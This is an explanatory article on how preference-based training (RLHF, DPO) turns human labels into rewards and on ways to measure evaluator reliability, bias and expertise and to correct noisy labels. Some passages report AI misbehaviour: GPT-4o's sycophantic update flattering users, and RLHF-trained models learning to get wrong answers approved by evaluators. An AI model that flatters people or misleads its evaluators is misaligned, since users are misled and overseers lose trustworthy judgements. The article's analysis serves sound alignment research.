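# Validating the sources of human feedback in preference-based AI training

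## How human judgements become a training signal

Preference-based training uses human judgements of an AI model's outputs to shape its behaviour. A language model first learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text, after which it can produce both good and bad answers. Developers then show people pairs of its outputs, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the outputs that people chose. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person who judges outputs is an *evaluator* (papers also use annotator, labeller, rater or teacher), and each judgement an evaluator makes is a *label*.

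The modern procedure dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without giving them access to the games' scores. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and picked the better clip. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, and between half an hour and five hours of this work was enough for most tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the procedure to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

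Dung and Mai (2025) call RLHF "a default ingredient in many LLM pipelines" in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They also caution that the method relies on evaluators recognising good performance. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, Anthropic describes crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection" and other tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the same model's training material, which may also include chats on which users pressed a feedback button.

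### From a choice to a score

A real comparison shows how little information a label holds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes one from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", a former president. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The evaluator preferred the second answer.

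This kind of training uses only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer from this comparison, not the evaluator's reason for choosing. The label would be the same whether the evaluator knew the right name, liked the longer answer or liked the caveat about checking sources.

A team of about 40 contractors produced such labels for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank four to nine answers to a prompt at once, which is quicker than judging pairs separately because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. To save money, they had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so any averaging over evaluators had to happen later, inside the model that learned from the labels.

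That second model is the *reward model*. It is typically a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number: a score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. Nobody ever gave the answers scores, so training has to work backwards from choices to numbers, and it does this with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

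Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.73, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that an evaluator will choose the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time. A gap of 3 would give 95%, and a gap of 0 would give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

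Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each label it minimises the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The strength of a label's pull on the scores equals one minus the probability the reward model gave to the recorded choice. If Ramaphosa scores 2 and Zuma scores 1, a label for Ramaphosa pulls with a strength of 0.27 and a label for Zuma with 0.73. Labels that contradict the current scores pull harder, whether they correct a wrong score or record an evaluator's mistake, because the formula does not distinguish between the two.

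Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves every probability unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point. They used the average score of answers their contractors had written.

### From a score to a changed model

Once it can predict labels, the reward model stands in for the evaluators, who could never read the huge number of outputs that reinforcement learning requires. The language model under training, which this literature calls the *policy*, writes an answer; the reward model scores it; and an algorithm, in the classic pipeline one named proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the policy a little towards answers with high scores. Training aims at

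$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the model before this stage, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π has moved from π_ref. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards strange texts that the reward model overrates.

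This objective has an exact solution. At the optimum, the odds between two answers equal their old odds multiplied by e raised to the score gap divided by τ. If a model starts out equally likely to give either answer about South Africa, the score gap is 1 and τ = 0.2, then the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148. The Ramaphosa answer ends up with more than 99% of the probability the two answers share, even though evaluators would prefer it only 73% of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a low τ still turns modest score gaps into near-certainties in behaviour, including gaps that come from scoring errors.

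*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the same relation in reverse. If scores determine the best policy, then the policy's own probabilities, measured against those of the reference model, can serve as the scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy to the labels in one step, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It still relies on the formula's assumptions about the evaluators.

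### One reward for everybody

In the formula, the score r depends on the prompt and the answer, and no symbol represents the person judging. Liu and colleagues note that the formula "implicitly assumes homogeneous feedback", meaning that the same probabilities apply whoever gives the label. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states this as a formal assumption that a single reward function underlies all the choices, and lists differences between annotators among the ways the assumption fails in practice.

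If 73 of 100 evaluators choose the Ramaphosa answer, the 100 could be similar people who each had a 73% chance of choosing it. They could also be 73 people who would always choose it and 27 who would always choose the other. Or 46 could have read carefully and all chosen it, while the other 54 clicked at random and split evenly. With one label from each person, the three datasets are identical, and the Bradley–Terry model fits the same gap of 1 to all three. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a stronger result by Qin and colleagues, that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

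Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. This caps any predicted probability at 95%. They used the same 10% for every contractor, careful or careless.

The basic formula cannot represent differences between evaluators, so researchers have extended it in two ways. Liu and colleagues describe a version that multiplies the score gap by a number β for each evaluator. At a gap of 1, an evaluator with β = 3 picks the higher-scoring answer 95% of the time, one with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with β = −1 picks it only 27% of the time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead gives each type of person a separate reward function r_i. Evaluators in the first version share a standard but differ in how well they track it, while in the second the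 standard itself varies between types of people.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the score produced by pooling comparisons from many evaluators depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function, and should not be mistaken for a neutral "human preference". For example, if every label counts equally, an evaluator who labels 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of one who labels 100, regardless of who judges better.

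### Reward, bias and noise

Treating all evaluators alike would do limited damage if their mistakes cancelled out. Whether they do depends on the kind of mistake. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, split the feedback from evaluator m into three parts, within a model of learning from fallible evaluators that they call the Social MDP:

$$r^{(m)} = R^* + b_m + \varepsilon^{(m)}$$

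R* is the *latent reward*, the true quality that training is meant to track. Nobody observes it directly; Rafailov and colleagues likewise introduce it as something "which we do not have access to". The term b_m is the evaluator's *systematic bias*, an error that points the same way each time, and ε is noise, which is as likely to push the judgement up as down. (The equation presupposes that there is one R* to be right about. If two evaluators honestly want different things, their difference ends up in the bias term, whether or not it belongs there.)

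If 100 evaluators score the same output with noise of standard deviation 2, any one of them will often be off by two points. If none of them is biased, their average is typically off by only 2/√100 = 0.2, and with 10,000 evaluators by 0.02. Collecting more labels is therefore a good way to reduce the effect of noise.

Now suppose that 80 of the 100 evaluators share a bias of +1, which adds 80/100 = 0.8 to the average. With 10,000 evaluators and the same proportion biased, the extra labels reduce the noise to 0.02 but still leave the average 0.8 too high.

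A bias affects training only if it favours some kinds of output over others, because training uses comparisons and a bias of +1 on every output cancels out. Suppose a cautious answer is half a point worse than a direct one, but 80 of the 100 evaluators add a point for caution. The cautious answer then leads by 0.3 points on average. If the reward model learns that average, training at τ = 0.2 multiplies the odds in favour of the cautious answer by about 4.5, whereas training on the latent reward would have divided them by about 12.

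The instructions given to InstructGPT's evaluators may be partly why the model hedged too much. When Ouyang and colleagues, who developed it, asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the outcome and listed the factors involved. They note that the pumpkin would probably explode. They had told evaluators to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that evaluators therefore favoured answers that hedge and that the reward model picked this up. If so, hiring more evaluators under the same instructions would have reproduced the bias.

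To check whether reward models could predict the choices of new people, Ouyang and colleagues split their evaluators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of unfamiliar evaluators with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the evaluators they had learned from. So the scores reflected more than individual quirks. But the test would miss a bias that all five groups share, because the unfamiliar evaluators would confirm it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to judge a model with the same pool of people who trained it, because success shows only that the model fits their judgements, not that those judgements capture what matters.

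Comparing evaluators with one another can misidentify which ones are biased. In the example with 100 evaluators, the average is 0.8 above the latent reward R*. Ignoring noise, the 80 biased evaluators are 0.2 away from that average and the 20 unbiased ones are 0.8 away, so anyone who judged evaluators by their distance from the group would dismiss the unbiased ones. Comparing evaluators with R* would reveal the mistake, but nobody knows R*, so identifying biased evaluators requires some other evidence.

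## Reliability, bias and expertise as separate properties

Labels can be wrong because an evaluator is inconsistent, is biased, or cannot tell which answer is better, and each problem needs a different measurement.

*Reliability* is the extent to which a label stays the same when the same evaluator or a different one judges the item again. In Ghasemi and Crowley's equation, it depends on the noise term ε. *Bias* is the term b_m, an error that consistently favours one kind of output over another. *Expertise* is accuracy, the share of an evaluator's labels that match the latent reward R* on a given subject and with given means of checking. The equation has no separate term for expertise. An evaluator who does not understand medicine may guess, which adds noise, or trust whichever answer sounds more confident, which adds bias.

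Researchers can measure reliability without knowing the right answers, so it is the easiest of these properties to measure and the one that papers report most often, but it is also the weakest evidence that a label is correct.

### Consistency over time

The most direct measure of reliability is *test–retest consistency*, which is how often an evaluator makes the same choice when shown some of the same pairs again after a delay. An evaluator who picks answer A with probability p on each occasion repeats the choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², so someone who flips a coin scores 50%.

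How often an evaluator repeats a choice depends on the pair of answers as well as on the evaluator. Under the Bradley–Terry model, evaluators choose the better answer 73% of the time when the two answers' scores differ by 1, so an evaluator who fits the model perfectly would repeat the choice only 61% of the time. When the scores differ by 3, that evaluator would repeat the choice 91% of the time.

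*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) ran this test on preferences about how a language model should use its memory of a user. Ten participants judged pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, the rate expected if people pick the answer they favour 80% of the time. They repeated their choice in 17 of the 29 comparisons where their first preference was slight (59%), and in 34 of the other 46 (74%). The sample is small, but about a third of these labels changed after three days, and a dataset with one label per pair would not show this.

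### Agreement between evaluators

The other way to measure reliability is to compare evaluators with each other. The raw agreement rate, which is the share of items that two evaluators label the same way, can be badly misleading.

Take two evaluators who never read the answers. Each clicks on the first answer 90% of the time and on the second 10% of the time, at random. Both click "first" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both click "second" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82% of items. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

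$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that two people with these clicking habits would reach by chance. For the two random clickers, both are 0.82, so κ = 0. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two evaluators who label the same items, and Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two. Krippendorff's alpha is defined as α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of evaluators and with missing labels, and on a rating scale it can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. For the random clickers, D_o and D_e are both 0.18, so α = 0.

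*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts from a pool of 16 judge each of 5,651 pairs. Any two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Chance agreement is 50% when evaluators choose each side about equally often, which gives the Fleiss' kappa the paper reports, (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.428.

Correcting for chance agreement can also mislead in the other direction. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when a model should apply a user's remembered preferences, reports 99.5% agreement between two annotators on 200 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.000. This would happen if one annotator gave the same answer all 200 times and the other gave it 199 times, because chance agreement would then also be 99.5%. On another question in the same check, where chance agreement was about 50%, the annotators agreed 99.25% of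 the time and kappa was 0.985. Exceptions on the first question were too rare to show whether the annotators would recognise one, so the kappa of zero isn't evidence that anyone was careless. The same problem would arise with safety labels if nearly all the outputs were harmless.

People can also be much more consistent with themselves than with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of model responses on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point. This is a lenient test, though two random ratings would be that close only 52% of the time. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.606 for similarity of form but 0.329 for similarity of meaning. One plausible explanation is that annotators had steady but differing ideas of what "similar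 in meaning" meant.

Annotators can also agree with each other more than with their own earlier scores. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new and old scores did. They may have converged on a better understanding of the task or on a shared habit, and the correlation doesn't show which.

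### What an unstable answer can mean

A low test–retest score shows that an evaluator's judgments changed, but not why. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) borrows an explanation from survey research. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question at different times gave nearly unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion and had supplied one out of politeness. The paper sorts labels into four types, with examples from PRISM in which one evaluator scored the same answer more than once on a 100-point scale.

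| Type | What the evaluator does | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or count for less |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way; interpret with caution |
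| Measurement artifact | Misreads the answer or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen evaluators |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, which may still be forming | A reply that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

Some instability is therefore useful information. An evaluator who prefers A to B 75% of the time may have a real but weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible, but they object to treating it like a label from someone who had no view.

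To tell the types apart they define four consistency tests:

- Over time: the evaluator judges the same item in a later session.
- Framing: the evaluator judges the same request in different words.
- Order: the evaluator sees the same two answers with their positions swapped.
- Cross-item: the evaluator judges different items that involve the same value, such as privacy, and the test measures how well the ratings correlate.

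The score for time, framing and order is the share of repeated items on which the two responses match. On a 100-point scale, two ratings match if they are within some threshold of each other, such as 15 points.

The order test matters because it can expose a bias that a test of consistency over time misses. An evaluator who clicks at random, but on the first answer 90% of the time, would score 82% on consistency over time, above the 68% of the real participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If the answers were swapped, this evaluator would pick the same answer only 18% of the time.

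Ghafouri and colleagues applied the tests of time and framing to existing data. For the time test, they searched PRISM for evaluators who had scored exactly the same answer at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These proportions deserve little weight. The search kept only contradictory ratings, so it cannot show how common contradictions are, and the paper's estimates for similar prompts in PRISM are 20% in one table and about 55% in another. The researchers also used content to decide the type. They classed all 18 contradictions on greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes because they reasoned that nobody could have a preference about a greeting, but an inattentive evaluator could have produced the same scores.

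For framing, they used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases an evaluator's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. Two of these pairs show why instability and bias need separate measures. One pair asked how to reverse-engineer an app for security research. About 22% of evaluators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the changes went both ways and the averages were nearly equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. The other pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. A similar share of evaluators changed by more than 30 points, but here the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More evaluators would smooth out the first kind of instability and leave the second in place. (One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably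 find one of the reactor prompts more alarming.)

Ghafouri and colleagues also used a measure related to the cross-item test. It compares how much an evaluator's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary within random sets of that evaluator's ratings. The steadier half of the evaluators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Dropping the other half would therefore make the dataset stricter, but the test does not show whether the stricter ratings are more accurate. An evaluator who gave every self-harm prompt the same high score would count as perfectly steady, even if they did not distinguish requests for safety advice from requests for instructions.

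### Bias

Consistency tests cannot detect an evaluator who consistently applies the wrong criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of "helpful", which one evaluator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both evaluators could still get perfect consistency scores.

An evaluator who always prefers the longer answer is an extreme case of reliability without accuracy. This evaluator makes the same choice every time, regardless of the order of the answers, and two such evaluators agree on every pair, with a kappa of 1. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, both evaluators are wrong on the other 40%.

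Measuring an evaluator's bias towards length requires knowing which answers are better. The bias can then be measured as the rate at which the evaluator picks the longer answer when the shorter one is better, minus the rate at which they pick the shorter answer when the longer one is better. An evaluator who always picks the longer answer has a bias of 100% − 0%, or 100 points. One who flips a coin has a bias of 50% − 50%, or 0, so an evaluator can be free of this bias and still give no useful information about which answer is better.

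In April 2025, a biased source of labels affected ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

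Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and completed the launch on 25 April, a decision it later called "the wrong call". On 27 April it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began to restore the old version.

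The trial could not have corrected the bias, because it relied on the same kind of user judgement that had helped to cause the problem. A larger trial would have reduced the noise but not the preference for agreement. There were far fewer testers, but they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour.

User ratings still provided useful information. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A source can help identify bad answers while being biased toward flattering ones. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback, which suggests that users might have rated the same answers differently later. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the user ratings and kept the other changes, so it is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

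### Expertise

The table compares four imaginary evaluators. As before, the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs. Half the questions are about chemistry and half are about law.

| Evaluator | Repeats own choice | Bias towards length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100 points | 60% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Is right 80% of the time on any pair | 68% | 0 | 80% |
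| Is right 95% of the time on chemistry, guesses on law | 70% | 0 | 95% on chemistry, 50% on law |

A developer who kept only the most consistent evaluator would keep the one who judges responses by their length and drop the one who is right 80% of the time. Overall accuracy would be a better guide, but the chemist's would be 72.5%, which doesn't match that evaluator's accuracy in either subject. So a useful measure of expertise is accuracy on questions with known answers, calculated separately for each subject.

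In practice, expertise and reliability often go together. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people identify techniques of social influence before and after a long period of annotation. Experts agreed with their own earlier labels more than non-experts did (an average alpha of 0.514 against 0.394), and they agreed more with each other. But the paper points out that perfect agreement with one's earlier labels would rule out any gain in competence. An evaluator who learns to spot an error will contradict their earlier labels, which lowers their test–retest score.

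Expertise also depends on what the evaluator can check in the time available. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged the outputs of small language models before and after reinforcement learning. In a reading task, 35 people recruited on the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right. They could consult the passage and see a model's argument for one of the answers. In a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run the program. The correct answers came from readers with no time limit for the reading task, and from an average of 34 tests per problem for the programming task.

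Training made the models' outputs more popular with evaluators but hardly more correct. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved the wrong output much more often afterwards:

| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong outputs approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of human judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
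| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' overall error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. The evaluators had the same knowledge as before, but their usual checks no longer worked on these outputs. An accuracy figure from before training can therefore overstate how well the same people will judge the trained model.

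Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenge the training half of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code for the reading task and found that it cut the passages so short that the model could not answer about 86–88% of the questions, and that the reward model never saw the passage. Under these conditions, the model could learn to sound right without learning to be right. They re-ran the version with the general reward using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but went back to shortened passages for the model and no passage for the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text accounts for most of the gain.

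The version of this critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes the original team's reply that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, since few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer. It weakens the finding about evaluators less, because they did have the passage and still approved more wrong answers. But the re-run covered only one of the three set-ups and involved no human evaluators, so it cannot show how often people would approve the wrong answers a model still gives when trained on the full text.

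## Judging the source or judging the single label

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can act on the evaluators or on the labels. *Source-level filtering* gives each evaluator a trust weight, possibly zero, and applies it to everything that evaluator labels. *Signal-level filtering* weights, corrects or drops individual labels, whoever gave them. If an evaluator with 1,000 labels fails a third of the test questions, source-level filtering makes all 1,000 count for less, including the correct ones. With signal-level filtering, the developer tries to find the wrong ones and keeps the rest.

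Both approaches need a standard of comparison, either the other labels or something outside them. The Dawid–Skene method (1979) estimates each evaluator's error rate from agreement with the other evaluators. Ghasemi and Crowley instead check evaluators against a few fixed safety rules, or axioms. For single labels, *sample selection* drops those that contradict a model trained on the same dataset, while *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to correct a large set of doubtful ones.

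| | Standard: the other labels | Standard: something outside the labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Source-level** (the evaluator) | Dawid–Skene | Axiom audits |
| **Signal-level** (the single label) | Sample selection | CleanRM |

Gold questions and qualifying tests for new evaluators belong with axiom audits, because they compare a person's answers with answers known in advance. Signed trust weights, which can go below zero for an evaluator who is reliably wrong, belong with Dawid–Skene, which compares an evaluator's labels with those of other evaluators. Repeated questions also belong with Dawid–Skene, but they compare an evaluator's labels with that evaluator's own earlier ones.

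The standard a method uses determines whether it can detect a mistake that most evaluators share. Whether it judges evaluators or single labels determines how many labels one piece of evidence affects. If it judges evaluators, one broken safety rule can lower the weight of thousands of an evaluator's labels on unrelated subjects. This is efficient if carelessness about safety predicts carelessness elsewhere, and unfair if it doesn't.

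### Correcting for an assumed error rate

The simplest signal-level correction changes the loss that DPO minimises, without trying to find the wrong labels. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) make this change on the assumption that each recorded label is the true preference flipped with some probability f, which is the same for every label and below one half.

Call the usual loss for a label L(recorded), and the loss it would have if the evaluator had chosen the other answer L(reversed). A correction already in use, conservative DPO, mixes the two:

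$$L_{\text{conservative}} = (1-f)\,L(\text{recorded}) + f\,L(\text{reversed})$$

Chowdhury and colleagues subtract instead, and rescale:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-f)\,L(\text{recorded}) - f\,L(\text{reversed})}{1-2f}$$

If the two answers about South Africa have a score gap of 1 in favour of Ramaphosa, the usual loss is 0.31 for a Ramaphosa label and 1.31 for a Zuma label. With f = 0.2, the robust losses are −0.02 and 1.65. If the true preference is for Ramaphosa, 80% of recorded labels are for him and 20% have flipped to Zuma. The average robust loss is then 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the usual loss without any flips. The robust loss for any single label differs from this value, but the differences cancel on average.

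The conservative version lacks this property. If 73% of labels would favour Ramaphosa without any flips, a 20% flip rate lowers the recorded share to 64%. Ordinary training then fits a gap of 0.57 instead of 1. Conservative training fits a gap of 0.34, because mixing in the reversed loss has the same effect as a second round of flips. Robust training recovers the gap of 1.

Chowdhury and colleagues show that, when labels are flipped at a rate f, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels to match ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. At 50% the labels contain no information, so more data would not help.

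The experimenters trained GPT-2 to write positive completions of film reviews. A separate sentiment classifier served as the latent reward R*, so they knew which label was right in each of the 10,000 training comparisons. They then flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps on these noisy labels, robust DPO scored 0.99, ordinary DPO 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. Ordinary DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model and used reinforcement learning, the robust loss again scored highest (0.94), but this time the conservative loss (0.87) beat no correction (0.78).

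These flips were random, as the formula assumes, and the experimenters had chosen the rate. With real evaluators, nobody knows f. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. But held-out labels from the same evaluators will reflect the same habits. Real errors also aren't random. An evaluator who always picks the longer answer is wrong only where the shorter one is better. A correction for random flips would strengthen this preference for length, because it treats the few labels that favor shorter answers as the likely flips.

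### Dropping labels that look wrong

Sample selection relies on neural networks' tendency to fit the common patterns in a dataset before they memorise the exceptions. A developer trains a model for a short time, computes the loss of every label, and drops or down-weights the labels with the highest losses. If the model scores answer A 3 points above answer B, a label for A has a loss of 0.05 and a label for B has a loss of 3.05, so the developer drops the label for B.

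Removing a label because it contradicts the current scores helps if the evaluator who chose B made a mistake. But if that evaluator noticed a factual error that most others missed, the developer has discarded a correction to those scores. Pan and colleagues object to sample selection in general because it can discard labels that are unusual but right.

An evaluator's whole record can show whether a strange choice was a slip or part of a pattern, such as 500 choices that nearly all oppose the scores. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, tested this on four simulated robot-control tasks in which some evaluators consistently preferred the worse behaviour. Their signed trust weights led to better results than RIME and MCP, two methods that work on individual comparisons. The result depends on most evaluators being reliable. The paper also describes RE-PO,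 which combines the two approaches by estimating each annotator's reliability and each label's correctness at the same time.

Filtering can also happen after a reward model has been trained on the labels. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that the scores of a reward model for computer code were more reliable when they were very high or very low than when they were moderate. They therefore sampled several programs per problem and trained only on the best- and worst-scoring ones. Before reinforcement learning began, this raised the fit between scores and actual correctness (R²) from 0.886 to 0.952. The method is not in the table because it discards a model's scores rather than human labels. It can make a flawed reward model less harmful, but it does not identify which evaluators or labels caused the flaws.

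### CleanRM: a few clean labels for many noisy ones

A single flip rate for a whole dataset is unrealistic. If a user asks to move a meeting to 10 am and one reply says 2 pm, almost everybody will reject that reply, but if one reply offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, people's choices will vary. Pan and colleagues therefore estimate a separate flip rate for each item.

CleanRM uses ratings of single answers, good (1) or bad (0), instead of comparisons. For each prompt and answer x there are two flip rates: μ(x) is the chance that a good answer gets a bad rating, and ν(x) is the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. The method has four steps:

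1. A small neural network predicts μ and ν for every answer in the noisy set.
2. Each noisy rating r becomes an estimate of the true rating, (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).
3. An algorithm pairs noisy items with clean items at the lowest total cost, where a pair costs more if its ratings or its contents differ. (This is a form of *optimal transport*.) Training adjusts the network's predictions to reduce the cost.
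4. The reward model trains on the noisy ratings with a loss corrected for the predicted flip rates. If μ and ν both equal f, this is the robust DPO correction.

Suppose μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3 for some answer. A good rating becomes 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 and a bad one becomes −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. Neither is a possible rating, but the averages are right. A truly good answer averages 0.9 × 1.17 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 1, and a truly bad one averages 0.3 × 1.17 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = 0.

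Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three public datasets. They set aside 5% of the training labels as clean and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that varied from item to item. The results below are R² scores on unflipped test labels. R² is the share of the variation in true ratings that the reward model accounts for. A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than predicting the average rating every time.

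| Dataset | No correction | Best rival without clean labels | Best rival with clean labels | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.286 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.769 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

Among the methods compared with CleanRM, the best with clean labels and the best without them performed almost equally well, so results depended on how a method used clean labels, not just on having them. When Pan and colleagues replaced the item-by-item flip rates with a single rate, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. CleanRM also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, though several other methods had a lower average absolute error.

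The better reward models led to safer language models. After reinforcement learning with an uncorrected reward model, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 for safety on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests. It scored 0.749 with the reward model from the best competing method and 0.794 with CleanRM's.

The weak point of this evidence is that Pan and colleagues simulated the noise, using a reward model trained on the clean labels to decide how often to flip each item's label. The flips therefore depended only on the item, as CleanRM assumes, and not on any annotator's habits. The "clean" labels were the datasets' original labels, so any mistakes in them were treated as correct. In practice, Pan and colleagues suggest getting clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation. These are not equivalent, because a majority vote over repeated annotations will include any bias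 that most annotators share, which moves CleanRM back into the left-hand column of the table.

### Checking people with models trained on people

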